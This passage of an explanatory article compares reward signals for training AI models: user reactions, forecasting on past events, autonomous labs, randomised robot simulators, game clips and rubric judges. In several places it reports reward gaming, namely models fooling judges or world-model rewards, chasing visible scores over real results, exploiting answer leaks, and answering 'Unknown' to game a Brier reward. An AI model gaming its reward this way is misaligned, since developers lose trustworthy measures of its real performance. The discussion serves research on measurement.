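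Even an honest user's response can be hard to interpret. RLinf's guide *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If the programmer stops to answer the phone, the model is trained as if its suggestion were bad. Such accidents mostly average out over millions of events, but a small company with a few hundred users doesn't have that many.

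Longer tasks make it harder to assign credit. Suppose an agent makes 40 edits over three hours and the user replies that the program doesn't work. Jackson and colleagues expect this judgment of the whole result to be a clearer signal than a reaction to one edit, but it doesn't identify which edits caused the problem.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model work this out in words. After a first attempt, the model receives feedback, writes a reflection on what happened and tries again. Training reinforces successful second attempts and builds the improvement into the model's ordinary behaviour. The paper reports gains over strong reinforcement learning baselines of up to 81% in complex multi-step environments and up to 11% on tool-using tasks. However, these environments allow an immediate second attempt, which a customer who has cancelled a contract usually won't give.

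### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Developers can train a language model on forecasting without waiting for new outcomes. They ask it about an event that happened after its pretraining data ends, supply only news published before the event, and score the answer immediately. The forecast has no effect on the event, so the model learns from real outcomes but not from the effects of its own actions.

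Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. A larger run added 100,000 generated questions. If the model gives an event a probability of p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is −(p − y)². The squared error (p − y)² is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If the event's true chance is q, the average Brier score is

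(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

An accurate forecast makes the first term zero. The second term is pure chance, which no forecaster can remove.

Chance makes single outcomes misleading. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident 90% forecast scores better, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the 90% forecast scores much worse, with 0.81 against 0.49. The 90% forecast therefore scores better 70% of the time, even though its average score is worse.

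Standard GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, which hides the size of those losses. In this two-forecast group, the 90% forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training would push the model towards overconfidence. Without the division, the average advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, which would push the model away from overconfidence.

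Turtel and colleagues saw this happen with standard GRPO: 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team added penalties for both. On 1,265 later questions, their best model, with seven forecasts combined for each question, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.151 for the market's prices.

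A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a Qwen model seven times larger scored 0.211. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before this training. Some of the gain may come from learning how often such questions resolve as "yes". If 30% of them did, answering 30% to every question would score 0.21.

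A model can also learn to gather its own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen model search the web during training and used filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. Training reduced the model's average number of search attempts per question from 3.8 to 2.25. Its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen, fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

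Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, at much lower cost. But its Brier score was 0.254 and Opus's was 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The team deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those on which the market was undecided, but market prices still scored 0.189.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report evidence of transfer beyond forecasting in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 forecasting questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score, because rewarding the Brier score alone led the model to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. After training, the model's stated confidence also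 matched its accuracy better on three tests that don't involve forecasting, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA (a test of factual knowledge).

The transfer here is in calibration, which can improve even if the model answers no more questions correctly. This transfer may not require training on real events. The reward favours honest statements of confidence on any question with a known answer, and Chandak and colleagues note that others have used an equivalent reward outside forecasting. Comparing the model with a copy trained on ordinary quiz questions would show how much training on news added.

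Questions about past events can give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' program selected contained the answer outright. When the team trained a model without removing these leaks, its forecasting got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the text.

### Results from a laboratory

In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent protein with material extracted from bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes over six rounds and six months. Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours. GPT-5 then received the yields in a data file and used them to design the next round.

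OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that models in such a set-up can learn from the results. Here the laboratory showed GPT-5 its results. This kind of loop works without changing the model's weights. Another GPT-5 user making a different protein would not benefit unless someone passed on the notes.

The project cut the cost per gram from $698, for the best published recipe, to $422. The yield rose by 27%, which by itself would lower the cost by about 21%, and cheaper ingredients account for the rest. Not all of the improvement came from GPT-5 studying results. Between the third and fourth rounds, the team improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the best published recipe. Performance then jumped. Giving a conventional optimisation program the same materials and number of experiments would show what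 the language model contributed. The figures come from the two companies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant.

*LabEvolver* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged. Its robot pours liquids and adjusts the acidity of solutions, and the system stores a record of what happened for reuse. In *WeightLoop* (2026), by contrast, a program uses the measurements from each batch of experiments to correct the weights of a scientific predictor, which then chooses the next batch. The paper tests this in cell biology, earthquake monitoring, weather prediction and fluid dynamics. The predictors are specialised, so there is little reason to expect improvement on unrelated work.

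Periodic Labs, launched in 2025 by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, wants to use automated experiments in physics and materials science to train general scientific models. At its launch, it described this plan but reported no results.

Laboratory feedback is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because an instrument measures only part of what a scientist cares about. *OPERA* (2026), a study of language models that run optical experiments, counts false gains by comparing the score shown to the model with a separate physical measure hidden from it. A decision counts as a false gain if the visible score rises by more than its variation between repeated measurements, but the physical measure does not.

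Some experiments take too many resources to repeat for every training update. To train a model that proposes improvements to other language models, a developer would have to run training to test each proposal. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) avoids this with a "research world model", a second language model that reads records of past experiments and predicts how much a proposal would help. This prediction serves as the reward.

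Predicting a proposal's result from past records takes far fewer resources than running it, but the prediction may be too low for a good idea unlike anything in the records, or too high for a bad idea that resembles past successes. If such bad ideas exist, training will lead the model to propose them. As with early indicators of customer renewals, developers have to keep checking the predictions against real results, here by running a sample of the proposals.

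### Simulated robots with varied physics

Learning by trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so engineers often train the robot in a simulator. No simulator has exactly the right friction, weights and motor delays, and a policy can learn to depend on the wrong values. Engineers usually address this by drawing new values at random for every simulated attempt, which applies the diversity hypothesis from the game-playing agents to physics. A policy that works across the whole range can't rely on any one set of values, and the real robot's values will hopefully fall within that range.

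OpenAI used the method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. The policy was trained only in simulation, but on the real hand it reached a median of 13 positions in a row before failing. A policy trained without the variation reached a median of zero. In simulation, the first policy's median was 50, the maximum the test allowed. Running the same policy in simulation and in reality is the most direct way to measure what a simulator leaves out.

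A year later, OpenAI's robot hand carried out the moves to solve a Rubik's Cube, after training in which the range of simulated physics widened automatically. It succeeded in only about 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions. Robots still have difficulty handling objects in 2026, according to a Helsinki talk by Vincent Mitchell of the AI company General Intuition, reported in the Finnish technology magazine ETN. He expects thousands of kinds of robot in the near future, each for a well-defined task, and thinks more and more of them will run on models trained first in simulation.

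### Game clips and eight minutes of robot data

General Intuition uses video games as a substitute for robot data. Its sister company, Medal, hosts clips that players upload, and the training clips include a record of the buttons the player pressed. From these, a model can learn which action a player took in each situation and what happened on the screen next. SIMA 2 also learned partly from recorded play, but General Intuition has a much larger supply. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reports a claim by the company's chief executive, Pim de Witte, that leading robotics models train on less than 1% of the action data available to his company.

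The company has shown a model called MIRA, which it developed with the research laboratory Kyutai using 10,000 hours of recordings of the car-football game Rocket League. MIRA simulates a four-player match without hand-written physics, predicting how the match will look after each key press at 20 frames per second. Another model could practise in this simulation, but only under the rules of Rocket League.

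General Intuition has also demonstrated a model on a four-legged robot after adapting it with eight minutes of real data, though there are no independent tests. If the model had learned something general from games about moving through a space, a few minutes of data might be enough for it to apply that knowledge to a new body. But the demonstration lacks a comparison with an otherwise identical model that got the same robot data and never trained on games.

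The distance also depends on what the model controlled. Many four-legged robots have built-in software that keeps them upright and accepts commands such as "forward" and "turn left". With such a robot, the model only has to learn something like a new set of game buttons, which is much closer to its training than controlling each joint.

Game clips do not record touch, force or wear, and players take risks that nobody would take with an expensive machine. De Witte presents the many crashes in simulated driving as an advantage, because a model can learn from rare accidents without hurting anyone. This argument is reasonable if the game's cars skid and crash roughly as real ones do. To measure the gap between performance in the game and on the robot, testers would have to compare success rates over many trials, in places the company had not chosen.

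### Rubrics for work without a verifier

For work such as giving medical advice, there may be no verifier or useful simulator. A reward model can score the answers, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. Gunjal and colleagues instead use a rubric, a checklist written for each question. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward is

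(total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, while avoiding a common mistake has a weight of 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to tell the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that meets only the other three still scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed sums can be brittle. They got better results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

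They trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a set that comes with rubrics by physicians.

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

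Either a reference answer or a rubric gave most of the benefit, and combining them added about four points. The training questions came from the same benchmark, so this is near transfer. In a separate science experiment, rubric training improved scores on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% over training with a judge that had no rubric. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the gain did not depend on a judge's preferences, but the team chose the training questions to match the test's subjects. Corecraft, which used expert rubrics for customer support, is better evidence of transfer to other benchmarks.

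Gunjal and colleagues tested the judges on about 3,000 HealthBench questions, each paired with a good answer and a deliberately damaged version of it, and counted how often a judge gave the good answer the higher score. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and small judges improved most. But the test covers only the kinds of damage the researchers introduced, and a model in training may find other ways to fool the judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the HealthBench scores could partly reflect skill at satisfying that particular judge.

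A rubric also doesn't measure what happens to the patient, and the physicians who write it can pass their mistakes on to the model. Measuring how well rubric scores match patient outcomes would require a clinical trial that follows patients who received advice from different versions of the model, with the delay and expense that rubrics are meant to avoid.

### Real and simulated signals compared

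The delay in this table is the time until the developer has a usable reward or result.

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Accuracy | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' responses at Cursor | Low per response, but requires a popular product | Usually under an hour for Composer | Real reactions, with accidents and a bias towards what pleases | None reported outside the product |
| Events that have already resolved | Low | None for past events | True outcomes, with a lot of chance | Better calibration on three other tests |
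| Ginkgo's experiments | High | About a day per reaction, a month per round | Direct measurement of yield | None, since the loop only shows results to the model |
| Simulators with varied physics | Mostly computing | Seconds | Good for effects the designers included | 50 positions in simulation, 13 on the real hand |
| Game clips with button presses | Low for a company that hosts them | None for recorded clips | Real human choices in invented physics | A company demonstration on one robot |
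| Rubrics and a judge model | Writing the rubrics, then one or more model calls per answer | Seconds | Limited by the rubric and the judge | Gains on medical and science tests close to the training questions |

Training on real outcomes has not produced wider transfer than training on simulations, but the comparison is unfair because the projects used different models and amounts of training, and most tested little beyond their own task. Cursor could run a fairer test because it has both simulated coding environments and real users for the same kind of work. It could train one copy of Composer in the simulated environments and another on outcomes from real users, with the same number of updates, then test both with new users and on office work that neither was trained on.
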